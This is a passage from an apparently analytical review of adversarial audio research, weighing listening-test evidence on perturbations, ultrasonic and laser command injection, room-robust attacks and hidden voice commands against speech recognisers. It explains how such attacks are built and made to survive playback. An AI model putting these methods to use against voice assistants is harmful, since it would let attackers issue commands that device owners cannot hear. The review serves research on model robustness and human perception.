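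Qin and colleagues define an imperceptible change as one that leaves people unable to tell the altered clip from the original. Their perturbations don't meet that definition, since people who heard both clips picked the right one two times in three. The evidence supports a weaker meaning of "imperceptible", which is that someone who hears the altered clip without the original is about as likely to report noise as with an ordinary recording. That may be enough for an attack. The important result for comparing recognisers with people is that a change people could barely detect in a direct comparison replaced the whole sentence in the recogniser's transcript.

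The test conditions probably made the perturbations seem less audible than they were. The researchers asked people to wear headphones but could not check, and a laptop speaker in a noisy room would cover up faint sounds. They did include a few questions with obvious answers and removed three people who got them wrong. They also let people replay the clips, which helps careful listeners. If the groups were equal in size, only about 26 people took each test. Listeners improved slightly with practice, doing about 3% better in the second half of a session than in the first.

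People's answers to the noise question also depended on which other clips they heard. When Qin and colleagues repeated the tests with far more audible perturbations, built to survive simulated rooms, only 6% of people reported noise in the clean clips, down from 19%. Because a yes-or-no question about noise has no fixed baseline, the forced choice gives the more trustworthy result.

### Expert listeners

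In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of unknown listening equipment by recruiting 15 audio and multimedia researchers, who typically use high-quality headphones at work. The perturbations targeted programs that remove background noise from speech, so the study is evidence about human hearing but not about speech recognisers. Because listeners in the 2018 and 2019 studies had still detected masked perturbations, the team kept theirs well below the computed threshold.

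Schwarzer and colleagues used an ABX test, in which a person hears clips A and B, then X, a copy of one of them, and has to say which one it matches. Fifteen experts each judged the same 12 pairs of clips, and 59% of their 180 answers were right, where chance is 50%. That would be clearly above chance if the answers were independent, but one unusually noisy clip could have raised everyone's scores together. After allowing for this, the researchers could not rule out guessing. Scores varied a good deal between listeners and between clips, and a few people may hear the difference reliably even if the average is near chance.

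It seems possible to make masked perturbations that even trained listeners mostly miss. But the computed masking threshold was too high, and researchers had to keep the perturbations well below it. Calculations that treat everything below the threshold as inaudible probably overstate how much of a recogniser's input people can't hear.

### Quiet recordings and the usual measures

Most papers on adversarial audio measure the added sound in decibels and report no listening test. Vadillo and Santana tested whether the usual measure matches what listeners hear. They built perturbations that each had to work, unchanged, on many recordings of the same one-word spoken command. These needed more added sound than the perturbations made for single recordings in their early trials, which nobody could plausibly hear.

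These perturbations were very quiet by Carlini and Wagner's measure, which compares the perturbation's peak with the recording's. Their mean level was below −40 dB for 11 of the 12 categories of sound, and at −40 dB the perturbation's peak is 1% of the recording's. Earlier papers had treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable.

The usual measure is misleading because a recording's peak falls within the word, while much of a one-second clip is near-silence on either side. Vadillo and Santana separated the word from the background by finding the stretch that holds about 95% of the clip's energy. Within the word, almost all the perturbations were far below −32 dB. Outside it, when they compared average levels, the great majority exceeded −32 dB and about half exceeded −20 dB, which is a tenth of the background's amplitude. A demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial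 Examples*, has two clips that show how the measures differ. By the usual measure, the perturbation in the second clip is 10 dB quieter than in the first (−35 dB against −25 dB), but by the proposed measure it is slightly louder (−8 dB against −9 dB).

The 18 listeners then took an ABX test, six for each level of loudness of the original recording:

| Original recording | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
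|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78–98% |
| Loud | 55.6% | 38–72% |

Each perturbation was about as strong in quiet recordings as in loud ones, so loud recordings masked it but quiet ones did not. Listeners also rated how natural the clips sounded. For quiet recordings, 86.9% of the altered clips received one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 14.7% of the clean ones. For loud recordings, the altered clips received high ratings slightly more often than the clean ones.

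Vadillo and Santana conclude that people cannot distinguish the perturbations in loud recordings. The data don't fully support this, because 36 answers from six people are also compatible with a true rate of 70%. The results for quiet and medium recordings are much firmer, since both intervals lie far above 50%. The journal version (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022) doubled the number of listeners to 36 and again found the standard measures unreliable.

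A perturbation of −31 dB, the average in Carlini and Wagner's main experiment, could therefore be obvious or nearly inaudible depending on the recording. Consistent with this, two thirds of Qin and colleagues' listeners heard noise in clips made by Carlini and Wagner's method.

### A measure learned by a neural network

A neural network might learn to match what people hear even if no simple formula does. Liu, Sang and colleagues tried this with music in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025). They had 200 volunteers rate the similarity of 10-second clips and altered versions, using 18,000 pairs. The volunteers then completed 45,000 trials in which they chose which of two altered versions sounded closer to the original.

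The researchers compared existing measures with the volunteers' judgments using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the clips in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.26 with the forced choices, and a measure based on an established model of hearing did little better, at 0.31. The best existing measure, which relies on a network trained on music, reached 0.44.

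Liu and colleagues then added another network on top of that one. They trained it to give a clip and its altered version nearly the same internal description, and to give different clips distinct descriptions. On clips held back for testing, its correlation with the volunteers' choices was 0.65. This is an improvement, but it leaves more than half of the variation in the listeners' rankings unexplained. Some of the unexplained part may be chance, because the study collected only one judgement for each pair of altered versions.

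It is unclear how well the learned measure would work for perturbations built to fool a recogniser. The alterations in the study were random noise, pitch shifts, speed changes and compression of the volume range, and none came from a search for changes that mislead a model. The speed changes also put the signal-to-noise ratio at a disadvantage, because it compares two clips sample by sample. A slightly faster copy soon falls out of step and scores badly, even if it sounds much like the original. During training, the network also received a description of each alteration, which nobody would have for an unknown attack. A learned measure can also have adversarial examples of its own. When Schwarzer and colleagues used neural networks to score how intelligible speech was, the search ended up fooling the scoring network.

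### Speech too quiet for most people to notice

The perturbations described so far sound like noise when they are audible. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, used ordinary synthetic speech and varied its volume. They mixed a voice naming a wrong answer into a video's soundtrack, then gave a multiple-choice question about the video to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 2025 model that takes in pictures, sound and text. Sixteen people watched other videos with speech added in the same way and reported whether they noticed an added voice and how many of its words they understood.

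The researchers multiplied the voice's amplitude by the volume shown in the table, so the voice is 32 dB quieter at 0.05 than at 2. With the voice muted, the model still chose that wrong answer 18.3% of the time.

| Volume | People noticed a voice | People understood at least some words | Model chose the spoken answer | Rise over muted voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 13.6% | 21.9% | 3.6 points |
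| 0.1 | 34.8% | 8.7% | 25.1% | 6.8 points |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 34.8% | 32.3% | 14.0 points |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 36.4 points |

At the lowest volume in the table, listeners missed the voice in more than three quarters of the ratings. The effect on the model was small at that volume, a rise of 3.6 points, or about 50 extra wrong answers over 1,385 videos. The large effects came at volumes where most or all people noticed the voice. Two newer models were also easy to sway in a separate run at volume 2. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the spoken answer 43.4% of the time, up from 9.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave it 32.2% of the time, up from 10.0%.

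The figures for people are much less certain than those for the model. The study has 180 ratings spread over eight conditions, with 22 or 23 in each, so 22.7% probably means 5 ratings out of 22. The true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. The small number of ratings may also explain why fewer people seemed to understand words at 0.1 than at 0.05.

Chen and Ghadiyaram suggest that speech people can't perceive could make such models less robust, but their data don't show that the model picks up speech that people miss. At every volume in the table, the share of ratings in which someone caught at least a few words was larger than the rise in how often the model chose the answer the voice spoke. The model was also responding to what the voice said, since random noise and unrelated speech had almost no effect on its choices. The faint voice is therefore quite unlike a masked perturbation,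 which carries no words that a listener could make out at any volume. The researchers did not ask people the model's questions, so we don't know whether a voice announcing the answer would have swayed people too.

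## Experiments through loudspeakers, rooms and microphones

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers fed sound files straight into the recogniser. A phone or smart speaker instead picks up sound through a microphone, often after a loudspeaker has played it and walls have reflected it. Researchers have fooled such devices in two ways that people often confuse. Some make the microphone produce a speech signal when nobody in the room can hear speech. Others play an altered recording over the air, meaning through a loudspeaker and into a microphone, and check whether the recogniser still outputs the wrong words. Only the altered recordings reveal much about the features a recogniser has learned.

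### Speech that exists only inside the microphone

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent spoken commands to phones and other devices as ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. The devices transcribed the commands because real microphones add a small distortion that grows with the square of the air pressure. The rises and falls in pressure during a rapid vibration cancel out on average, but their squares are never negative, so the average distortion varies with the strength of the vibration. If the strength of the ultrasound follows the waveform of a spoken sentence, so does the distortion. The device's normal filtering then removes the ultrasound and leaves an ordinary voice signal.

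To check how closely the ultrasonic version resembled ordinary speech, the researchers compared recordings of one spoken word, using a compact summary of the mel spectrum that many recognisers of the time took as input. On a scale where 0 means identical, a recording of audible playback differed from the original by 3.1 and the ultrasonic version by 7.6. They cite 8 as the usual limit for speech that a recogniser can handle, so the ultrasound produced a rough but usable copy. Siri transcribed the ultrasonic command on two of three iPhones running the same version of Apple's software, which suggests that success also depended on the hardware.

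In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) sent voice commands using light instead of sound, shining it at the microphone and varying its brightness to follow the waveform of a recorded command. To find out why this worked, they opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. Light on the chip that reads the signal produced an electric current, and the effect disappeared when they covered the chip. Light on the moving membrane still produced a signal, probably by making the membrane vibrate. They counted a command as received only if the device recognised every word, and every device they tested accepted commands sent this way.

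When someone standing beside the device hears nothing while the recogniser outputs a command, the two are receiving different signals, so the result does not show that the recogniser is excessively sensitive. A fair comparison would play the microphone's recording to the person, who would probably hear the command too. The gap is in the sensor, and a microphone that ignored ultrasound and light would close it. A better recogniser would not, because it would transcribe the speech recovered by the microphone even more accurately. A feature gap, by contrast, remains when the person and the recogniser receive the same sound.

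Papers on adversarial audio do not always make this distinction. Qin and colleagues list *DolphinAttack* among attacks on older recognisers that build new sounds from scratch, but Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) state in *IMPERIO* that ultrasonic attacks "are not adversarial examples". *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), which describes a similar ultrasonic attack, also contrasts its target, the microphone, with the recognition procedure that earlier studies attacked. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor attacks and adversarial attacks as separate threats.

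### What a room does to a perturbation

When someone plays an altered recording aloud, the recogniser and the people in the room receive much the same sound. The microphone picks up the direct sound, followed by many weaker, delayed copies that have bounced off walls and furniture. If x(n) is the sample that the loudspeaker plays at moment n, the microphone records

recorded(n) = h(0) × x(n) + h(1) × x(n − 1) + h(2) × x(n − 2) + …

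where h(k) is the strength of the echo that arrives k samples late. The whole list h is called the room impulse response, because it is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click.

People follow speech easily in an ordinary room, but a perturbation depends on its exact pattern. Echoes add delayed copies of it, the loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, and background noise covers the faintest parts. Qin and colleagues tested Carlini and Wagner's perturbations and their own masked ones, both of which had worked every time when given to the recognizer as files. In simulated rooms, both had a 0% success rate.

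The published remedy comes from research on images. Schönherr and colleagues cite a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle, because its makers had searched for a pattern that worked across many views. For sound, the computer simulates many rooms and looks for a perturbation δ that makes this quantity small:

average over rooms h of penalty(h ∗ (x + δ), t)

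Here h ∗ (x + δ) is the altered recording as it would sound in room h, and the penalty is again zero when the recogniser outputs the target text t. A pattern that works only with one room's echoes fails in the others and raises the average penalty, so the search moves away from it.

Perturbations seem to work better when they are built for a wide range of rooms than when they are closely matched to the real one. Schönherr and colleagues compared the two approaches in a laboratory with real loudspeakers. For speech recordings, the word error rate against the target text was 42.2% for the wide range and 65.0% for the close match, where a lower rate means a more successful attack. The wide range also did better for music and birdsong, though only slightly for music. Each comparison used at most 20 altered recordings.

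### Simulated rooms and human listeners

Qin and colleagues tried the method on Lingvo, the 2019 recogniser they had attacked with audio files. They tested 100 recordings in simulated rooms not used in the search. The table also gives the results of their three listening tests.

| Version of the recording | Exact target sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners reported noise | Listeners picked the clean clip as more natural | Listeners judged it different from the clean clip |
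|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 6% | – | – |
| Room-proof perturbation | 63% | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Room-proof and masked | 50% | 83% | 89% | 71% |

Echo disrupted the room-proof perturbations less than it disrupted natural speech. In the same rooms, Lingvo transcribed only 31% of the clean recordings without a mistake, down from 59% without echo. The search had adapted each perturbation to work on Lingvo despite echoes, which nobody had done for the recorded speech.

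The 50% success rate for masked perturbations may be too high. Qin and colleagues could make only 81% of the perturbations that withstood room acoustics less audible while keeping them robust, and they seem to report the success rate for that 81% alone. If the other 19% count as failures, the rate is about 40%.

Masking helped much less here than it had with files. After the same correction for false alarms as in the earlier tests, about 82% of listeners detected noise in the masked room-proof clips, compared with about 5% for the masked file versions. In the forced-choice test, d′ was about 2.7 for the unmasked room-proof perturbations and 1.7 for the masked ones, compared with 0.58 for the masked file versions. Masking did not come close to hiding the sound, but listeners still preferred the masked room-proof version to the unmasked one 91% of the time.

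Qin and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and imperceptibility, and argue that a louder perturbation can always be more robust. But in their results, raising the limit on the perturbation's size increased success only from 63% to 65%. They also didn't ask listeners which words they heard, which would have been useful for confirming that people still heard the original sentence through such obvious noise.

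These rooms were simulated. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations did not remain fully effective in real playback, where the loudspeaker and microphone add their own flaws to the room's echo.

### Real playback

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, hid each of three short phrases in two pieces of music, one instrumental and one with singing. They played each version ten times through a loudspeaker and ten times over the radio. For all six combinations of phrase and music, they found a version that made DeepSpeech, the recogniser Carlini and Wagner had attacked, output the exact phrase every time.

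The perturbations were strong, with signal-to-noise ratios from 13.4 dB, where the music has about 22 times the energy of the perturbation, down to 0.2 dB, where the two are almost equal. All three phrases needed a weaker perturbation in the song with singing than in the instrumental piece. Yakura and Sakuma suggest that the recogniser used some of the singer's speech sounds as parts of the phrase.

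Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, also hid commands in songs, but attacked Kaldi, the older hybrid recogniser. They built perturbations for the same commands both for files and for loudspeakers, which shows directly how much more added sound playback required. As files, all the commands worked at signal-to-noise ratios of 14 to 18.6 dB. Over the air, the two commands they tested needed ratios of 1.7 and 1.3 dB, which means the added sound had about 26 and 22 times as much energy, relative to the song, as in the file versions. Kaldi got 60% to 96% of the command's words right over the air, depending on the loudspeaker. This is an easier standard of success than Yakura and Sakuma's exact match.

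Longer sentences in ordinary rooms were much harder to produce. Schönherr and colleagues made 20 altered recordings for each condition, again for Kaldi, and played the usable ones five times each. At most 5 of the 20 produced the exact target text, and more echo generally made the results worse. When they also used hearing thresholds to make the perturbation less audible, at most 2 of 20 succeeded, and the word error rate against the target rose from 33–42% to 63–70%. They point out that an attacker may need only one recording that works. The low average success is also relevant to the comparison with human hearing, because it shows how easily a real room can stop a perturbation from producing its target sentence.

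### Causing errors and choosing the output

All these experiments tried to make recognisers from 2019 or earlier output a chosen text. *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a study from June 2026, aimed to cause as many errors as possible, which is easier. Its method converts the speech into a speech model's internal representation, changes that representation slightly, and turns the result back into sound, instead of adding noise to the recording.

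In one study, researchers played 100 altered English sentences through a loudspeaker, re-recorded them on phones, and measured a word error rate of 78.23%. Clean recordings that went through the same process had a rate of 7.45%, so playback and re-recording alone caused few of the errors. A small version of Whisper had a rate of 75.43% on altered recordings from a different collection, which it received directly as files. That figure is not directly comparable with the 78.23%, but playback does not seem to have weakened the effect much. The study covers three speakers and a fixed indoor arrangement, and the researchers call it preliminary. The recognisers it names, from the Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 families, all date from before 2025, so the result does not show how the newest systems respond to re-recorded sound.

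A rate of 78% does not make this untargeted attack stronger than one that produces a chosen sentence in half the rooms, because it can succeed with any of countless wrong transcriptions instead of one exact match. An echo that garbles one more word ruins a targeted attack but adds to the error count of an untargeted one. Exact matches are hard to get even with clean recordings. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, Lingvo got only about 15% of the words in such recordings wrong, but it made at least one mistake in 69% of the sentences.

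*Beyond Waveform Robustness* provides some evidence that people still hear the original words. Ten volunteers transcribed altered recordings with a word error rate of 5.47% and judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the clean versions. However, the paper does not say that the volunteers heard the re-recorded versions.

### More energy or different features

In the targeted experiments, the perturbations that still worked after being played in a room were generally louder. This may be because a room removes the features that recognisers use and people don't, leaving those that people can hear. If that were the only reason, a successful perturbation should start to sound like the target words. Another possible reason is that perturbations need more energy to work after playback, which alone should make them sound like louder noise.

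Echo alone gives little reason to expect the room to favour what people hear. At each frequency, a room strengthens or weakens the recording and the perturbation by the same number of decibels, which leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(level of δ + gain) − (level of x + gain) = level of δ − level of x

A perturbation that was 9 dB below the masking threshold before playback should therefore be roughly 9 dB below it afterwards. Qin and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they calculate the threshold from the original recording rather than the version with echoes. The approximation gets worse when echoes last much longer than the slices of sound used in the calculation. Background noise does remove faint sounds, whether or not a listener could have heard them in a quiet room.

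Yakura and Sakuma's experiments show that a perturbation's pattern strongly affects how much energy it needs to survive playback in a room. When they left simulated echoes out of the search and prepared the perturbation only for noise and a limited range of frequencies, it could still survive playback, but it needed about 22 times as much energy in one piece of music and 36 times as much in the other.

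The surviving patterns did not sound like the target phrases. Yakura and Sakuma asked 25 people about each of their six clips. Depending on the clip, between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, such as fuzzy music or a bad phone line, and nobody heard the phrase. The researchers then told listeners that the clip contained a voice and offered eight possible phrases. Most people said they could not tell. Of the 46 who chose a phrase, 6 (13%) were right, almost exactly the one in eight expected from guessing. With so few answers, the true rate could be between about 6% and 26%, but people clearly did not hear the phrases that DeepSpeech transcribed. A speech recognizer can evidently find words in a sound played through a real room, using features that people do not hear as words even when the sound is loud enough for many of them to notice.

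CommanderSong provides the best evidence for the other explanation. In Yuan and colleagues' measurements, the more noise a perturbation was built to withstand, the less the altered song resembled the original and the more it resembled a spoken version of the command. A version built on silence instead of a song also worked, and to the researchers it sounded quite similar to the spoken command. Making these perturbations robust seems to have made them more like ordinary speech.

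This evidence has limits. The similarity measure compared mel-based features rather than listeners' judgements, and the people who listened to the silent version knew what the command was. The search also targeted the sequence of speech sounds that Kaldi had found in a spoken recording of the command, which may have made the result more like speech. In a survey of 204 people, about 65% noticed something abnormal in the songs built for loudspeakers, compared with 15% to 28% for the file versions, depending on the type of music. Fewer than 1% thought they heard words other than the lyrics, and nobody identified a word of the command. Many blamed the noise on a loudspeaker or radio.

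There is therefore good evidence that targeted attacks need louder noise to survive playback, but not that they shift towards features that people share. The two are hard to separate in Qin and colleagues' results, because the perturbations designed to survive playback in rooms were both louder than the earlier ones and different in shape. Amplifying the earlier perturbations to the same loudness and testing them in the same rooms would show how much of the improvement came from loudness alone.

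## Sounds that machines transcribe and people report as noise

In most of the experiments so far, listeners heard an ordinary sentence or song with a perturbation added. Hidden voice commands sound like static or garbled noise to a casual listener, with no ordinary recording underneath, yet a recogniser transcribes them as speech. If people hear no words in them, the recogniser shows excess invariance, because it gives noise and speech the same transcription. That conclusion depends on how well researchers have established what people hear.

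### Speech without the parts a recogniser ignores

The attack in *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) relied on the fact that a recogniser discards most of the sound it receives. Sphinx, an open-source recogniser they attacked, took in 160 new samples every 10 milliseconds and reduced each frame to 13 numbers based on the mel scale. Many different waveforms give almost the same 13 numbers. The researchers converted a spoken command into numbers of this kind, then built a new sound from only those numbers and some added noise. The new sound lacked much of what a listener relies on but still had the features a recogniser uses. Recognisers in 2026 keep several times as many numbers per frame, so they discard less.

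The researchers first tried this on phones that used Google's recogniser, without knowing how it worked inside. They played three commands in a room with background noise and asked Mechanical Turk workers to write down what they heard.

| Command | Phones, clear version | Phones, altered version | People, clear version | People, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
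| Second | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Third | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The first command fits the idea of a hidden command well, since disguising it made it much harder for the listeners to understand but no harder for the phones. People recognized the third command far better than the phones did. Carlini and colleagues had listened to that clip and thought it unintelligible, and they admit they were wrong. They suggest that their American listeners may have been primed to hear the phrase because it is so common in the United States.

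For the hardest clips, the researchers used white-box access to Sphinx and didn't start from a recording of speech. They searched for a sound that Sphinx would match to the right sequence of phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language. They made each phoneme very short because they thought people depend on normal timing more than Sphinx does. Sphinx correctly transcribed one of these commands in 82 of 100 plays through a loudspeaker.

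People wrote 377 transcriptions of the hardest clips, and four of the researchers judged that only one had the same meaning as the command. They accepted 230 of 310 transcriptions (74%) of clearly spoken commands. Three quarters of the transcriptions of hidden commands shared no words with the real command. Carlini and colleagues round the success rate for hidden commands to 0% and describe them as commands that people "cannot understand at all".

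Laziness is unlikely to explain this result, because the workers could replay the clips and earned a bonus for each correct transcription. But the result is less absolute under a more lenient count, since about a tenth of the transcriptions (37 of 377) had at least half the phonemes right. Those answers captured much of the command's sound without its meaning.

In a second test, Carlini and colleagues placed a hidden command between two clearly spoken phrases, and only 24% of the workers tried to transcribe it. The researchers concluded that most people did not believe it was speech. That doesn't follow, because someone who recognizes a sound as speech but can't make out a word may also leave a blank.

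*Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) describes a smaller test with a similar outcome. Seventeen people heard twelve nonsense sounds that Google Assistant had accepted as commands. Three correctly wrote down one command, and nobody else got any. Eight found no meaning in any of the sounds. One person wrote down nonsense syllables, some of which nearly rhyme with one of the commands. Those syllables count as a failure in a transcription test, though the listener had evidently picked up much of the sound.

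### Different waveforms, nearly the same numbers

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks that need no knowledge of the model because they exploit the signal processing that comes before it. A typical front end drops phase, so an attacker can scramble the fine timing of a waveform while leaving its spectrum much as it was. The result sounds harsh and broken up, but the model receives almost the same numbers as before. The researchers also added high frequencies, which a person hears and a recogniser filters out.

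Researchers produced about 20,000 altered clips that recognisers still transcribed correctly. Each of the ten recognisers they tested, several of them neural networks, transcribed at least one altered version of every phrase it was given.

If a model receives the same numbers for two sounds, training cannot teach it to tell them apart. Abdullah and colleagues therefore argue that more robust models would not stop the attack. On their account, the excess invariance lies more in the front end, which engineers designed, than in anything the model learned. This makes hidden commands weaker evidence about learned features than perturbations, which work through whatever the model has learned to use.

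The evidence about people is much more limited, because Abdullah and colleagues ran no listening test. They argued that a small survey would produce only anecdotes, and relied on published research showing that people hear abrupt, discontinuous sounds as noise. They also criticised Carlini and colleagues' online test, in which nobody could control the listeners' age, first language, hearing or equipment.

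Those are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they can't explain why workers on the same website understood 74% of the clear commands and almost none of the hidden ones. General facts about hearing are also not enough to tell how intelligible a particular clip is. Abdullah and colleagues narrowed down their clips by how distorted they should sound and suggest picking the worst by ear. Carlini and colleagues had misjudged one of their own clips by ear. *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2022) cites Abdullah and colleagues' work as a case where the hidden commands do sound like speech.

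### Asking people to choose

The psychologists Lepori and Firestone object to using free transcription as the measure of what a person has perceived. A listener may catch a rhythm, a few phonemes or a single word and still write nothing, out of caution or because the fragment doesn't seem worth reporting. A recogniser's output can be inspected directly and isn't affected by such reluctance. They point to patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain who cannot say how a line is oriented but answer correctly when made to choose between horizontal and vertical. They call tasks like this "sensitive tests" and recommend them for any comparison of people with machines.

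They ran five experiments on hidden commands and recruited 100 people for each. Before collecting data, they registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and rules for excluding participants, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They used Carlini and colleagues' code to make new clips of the hardest kind of command.

A separate check confirmed that people could not transcribe such clips. Listeners who heard them once got 0.6% right, and a second group who could replay them as often as they liked got none right. For clear versions of the same phrases, the scores were 97% and 99.1%.

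In the forced-choice tasks, by contrast, every score was significantly above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The last column corrects for lucky guesses in the same way as for Qin and colleagues' listening tests, assuming that a listener either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

| Task | Correct | Share known, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the speech from a clip and the same clip reversed | 70.6% | 41% |
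| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% | 24% |
| Choose the last word of a phrase | 67.6% | 35% |
| The same, with the options shown after the clip | 67.8% | 36% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 29% |

In the first experiment, each listener judged 54 pairs. A clip and its reversal have the same length, the same overall intensity and the same mix of frequencies, so nobody could succeed by choosing the louder or the higher-pitched one. Only the order of events differs. The score of 70.6% corresponds to a d′, the standardised distance between the two kinds of sound, of

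d′ = √2 × z(0.706) ≈ 1.414 × 0.542 ≈ 0.77

This is a modest difference, not far above the 0.58 for Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations.

When Lepori and Firestone used Carlini and colleagues' five clips, the score was 68.9%. A direct repeat with their new clips gave 63.8%, a d′ of about 0.50. The original analysis excluded everyone who failed even one attention check, which left 56 people. The repeat gave extra reminders about the checks, so 73 people stayed in. The higher score may therefore come partly from an unusually attentive group, although Lepori and Firestone report that all their results remained significant when they excluded nobody.

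Reversal is an imperfect control. Natural sounds tend to begin sharply and fade slowly, so a reversed sound swells and then stops abruptly. Listeners might notice this pattern without hearing any speech, as Lepori and Firestone acknowledge.

The second experiment played one clip at a time, which is closer to hearing an odd noise at home. People labelled 63.0% of the forward clips as speech, but also 38.5% of the reversed ones. Accuracy fell from 70.6% in the first experiment to 62.2%, but most of that drop probably reflects the format of the test. A listener with a d′ of 0.77 should get about 65% right without a second clip for comparison.

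Neither of the first two experiments shows that anyone understood a word. In the third, Lepori and Firestone took phrases such as "It is no use crying over spilled milk", removed the last word and turned the rest into a hidden command. Listeners then chose between the missing word and the last word of another phrase, for instance between "milk" and "medicine". None of the missing words occurred in any clip, so people had to recognise some of what came before to do better than chance. Lepori and Firestone used the 20 of 54 phrases that people had classified best in the second experiment, so scores would probably have been lower for typical clips.

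The answer options could also have acted as hints. Someone who sees "medicine" may think of "laughter is the best medicine", replay the clip and hear the phrase in it. Carlini and colleagues had warned that hidden commands become much easier to hear once a person knows the words. The fourth experiment therefore showed the options only after the clip had ended. People were right on 69.8% of the trials in which they played the clip only once, so replaying it with the options in view cannot explain the result. That figure may slightly overstate how well people do on a single hearing, because they chose when to replay and probably replayed the clips they found hardest.

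People can complete a proverb after catching a single telling word, such as "crying", so the fifth experiment tested whether they could follow a whole message. It used 110 spoken arithmetic problems, such as "six minus two". Hearing part of a problem could still help. Six subtractions of single digits give 4 but only one gives 9, so a listener who caught only "minus" should choose the smaller option, and one who caught only "plus" should choose the larger.

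To check for this kind of strategic guessing, Lepori and Firestone examined the trials where it leads to the wrong answer. These were subtractions where the larger option was right and additions where the smaller one was. People got 67.8% of them right, slightly more than their 64.6% overall. If they had relied on the strategy, they would have done worse on these trials than on the others.

Lepori and Firestone conclude that listeners understood all or nearly all of each problem, since one misheard word would spoil the answer. This slightly overstates the result, because hearing only the two numbers was usually enough to choose correctly. Someone who heard "six" and "two" but missed the word between them would know that the answer was either 8 or 4, and the wrong option, a random number, would usually be neither. Even so, picking out two of three words is far more than the transcription tests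 had suggested people could do.

### How much the overlap amounts to

Lepori and Firestone argue that people and the recogniser have more in common than the earlier tests implied. In the preprint of their paper (Lepori and Firestone, 2020), they wrote that relying on explicit reports can make researchers "underestimate the overlap" between human and machine perception. In the published version, they changed "underestimate" to "misestimate" and added that a sensitive test could also confirm a difference, which would then be more convincing.

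Their results do change the description of what people hear. A sound that lets someone solve a spoken sum is badly degraded speech, not noise. The recogniser's behaviour also looks less like an error. If people can partly recover the words from the sound, a recogniser that transcribes them all has arguably done its job well. A similar doubt could arise about model metamers, which people can also hear as noise while a model recognises them as speech.

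The machine still does far better than people. Carlini and colleagues report that Sphinx correctly transcribed over 90% of such phrases when it received them as files, with its whole dictionary to choose from. People knew the answer to perhaps 29% of the sums when given two options. Lepori and Firestone made the task easier only for people. Giving the machine the same kind of choice would still leave a wide gap, because a recogniser that can transcribe a whole phrase would rarely choose wrongly between two transcripts. The excess invariance is smaller than it first appeared, but it remains, since Sphinx, unlike people, treats a hidden command much like clear speech.

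The two-option format also makes it hard to tell how much a listener understood. A single vowel may be enough to rule out one of two words, but choosing from a list of twenty would require hearing more. Nearly all the phrases were also familiar, so some of the listeners' success came from their knowledge of English. Lepori and Firestone reply that real commands are also short and predictable, which is a fair point about security but doesn't make the comparison with machine hearing more even. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, Sphinx could not rely on familiar phrases, because any word could follow any other with equal probability.

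Sphinx is also an old design that uses a statistical model rather than a neural network. Lepori and Firestone think this strengthens their case, because nobody expected such a system to resemble the human mind. But its designers built in some of the resemblance by giving it features on the mel scale, which copies human hearing, and a dictionary of phonemes, which comes from the study of human speech. A sound tailored to match those phonemes should retain something that people can recognise. Neural recognisers learn more of their features from data, so the results for Sphinx indicate little about whether people could follow sounds built for those features.

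### Neural recognisers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test in which people choose between possible meanings of noise-like sounds built to fool a neural recogniser. More recent listening tests have mostly measured whether people notice the attack.

In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), listeners labelled each clip as normal, noisy or containing background speech. If they chose speech, they wrote down the words, then tried again after a second hearing. They recognised 3.68% of the commands over loudspeakers and 22.63% over headphones, about six times as many, which supports Abdullah and colleagues' complaint about uncontrolled equipment. The procedure probably underestimates what people understood, because anyone who labelled a clip as noisy did not have to guess at its words.

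*GhostWord* (2026) includes a forced-choice test on a neural recogniser, but people had to pick which word in a sentence the researchers had altered. Given three words and "none" to choose from, they were right 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% for uniform guessing. They rated the altered word as clear or understandable in almost 95% of answers, so these sounds were not noise to them.

*Hearing Without Noticing?*, a 2026 study of commands hidden in music, tested five commercial recognisers and three voice assistants. Of 200 people who heard the clips, 55.6% took them for harmless audio. That is useful for security, but a person who takes a clip for ordinary music might still do better than chance if asked which of two commands it contained.

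## Distorted speech that people follow and machines do not

Hidden voice commands are sounds that a recogniser can transcribe but most people can't. Distortion can also have the opposite effect, so that people still understand speech that the recogniser gets wrong. This is excess sensitivity, as are the errors that perturbations cause. But most of the experiments below remove or rearrange a known part of the speech instead of searching for whatever misleads one model. A failure is therefore a better clue to what the recogniser was using.

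### Removing the faint parts of speech

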